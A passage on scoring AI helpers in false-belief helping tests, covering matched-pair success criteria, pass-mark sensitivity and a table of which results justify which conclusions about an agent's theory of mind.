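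Success in at least one run is a poor measure for a helping test. A helper that chooses at random between two kinds of help has an 87.5 per cent chance of being right at least once in three runs. Requiring success in every run is much stricter, but a helper that always fetches the object would still score 100 per cent in the false-belief condition. The solution is to count a run as successful only if the helper responds correctly to both episodes of a matched pair. A helper that always fetches the object then scores zero on all three measures, and one that chooses at random succeeds in all three runs on only 1.6 per cent of pairs.

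Some tests score help on a scale, so the choice of pass mark also needs checking. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, ranks models by success in every run. The ranking barely changed between pass marks of 0.70 and 0.80 but shifted more at 0.60 and 0.90.

### From results to conclusions

The table applies only if the helper knew the facts, could help and had a reason to, and if the relevant difference was statistically reliable.

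| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The helper succeeds in false-belief episodes, with no true-belief episodes for comparison | It can give the right help in this scene. It may do the same whatever the actor believes. |
| Its help is the same in both conditions | There is no evidence that it uses the actor's belief. It may still attribute beliefs but have a very high or low goal prior. |
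| Its help changes, but the actor's absence or the adults' manner also differs between conditions | It responds to something that differs between the conditions, which may be the context. |
| Its help changes between conditions that match in everything except what the actor saw | It takes account of what the actor has seen. |
| It also helps a mistaken actor differently from an ignorant one who has shown the same interest in the object | It tracks more than whether the actor is ignorant. |
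| After an unseen swap, it brings the object the actor expects to find, including when a third object rules out simply choosing the other box | It keeps track of where the actor last saw particular objects. Whether this amounts to attributing a belief is open to dispute. |
| It also helps correctly when the actor is wrong about what an object is | It represents how the actor thinks of the object as well as where she thinks it is. |
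| It helps mistaken actors but also interrupts people who need nothing | It lacks restraint, and its success with mistaken actors may come from helping everyone. |
| It reports the actor's belief correctly but gives the wrong help | It has literal theory of mind in this task but does not show functional theory of mind. |
| It responds correctly to matched pairs in some runs but not in others | It can sometimes respond appropriately but is not reliable. If its rate is no better than chance, even this conclusion fails. |
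| Some training runs produce a helper that uses beliefs and others do not | The training method can produce such a helper but does not do so dependably. |
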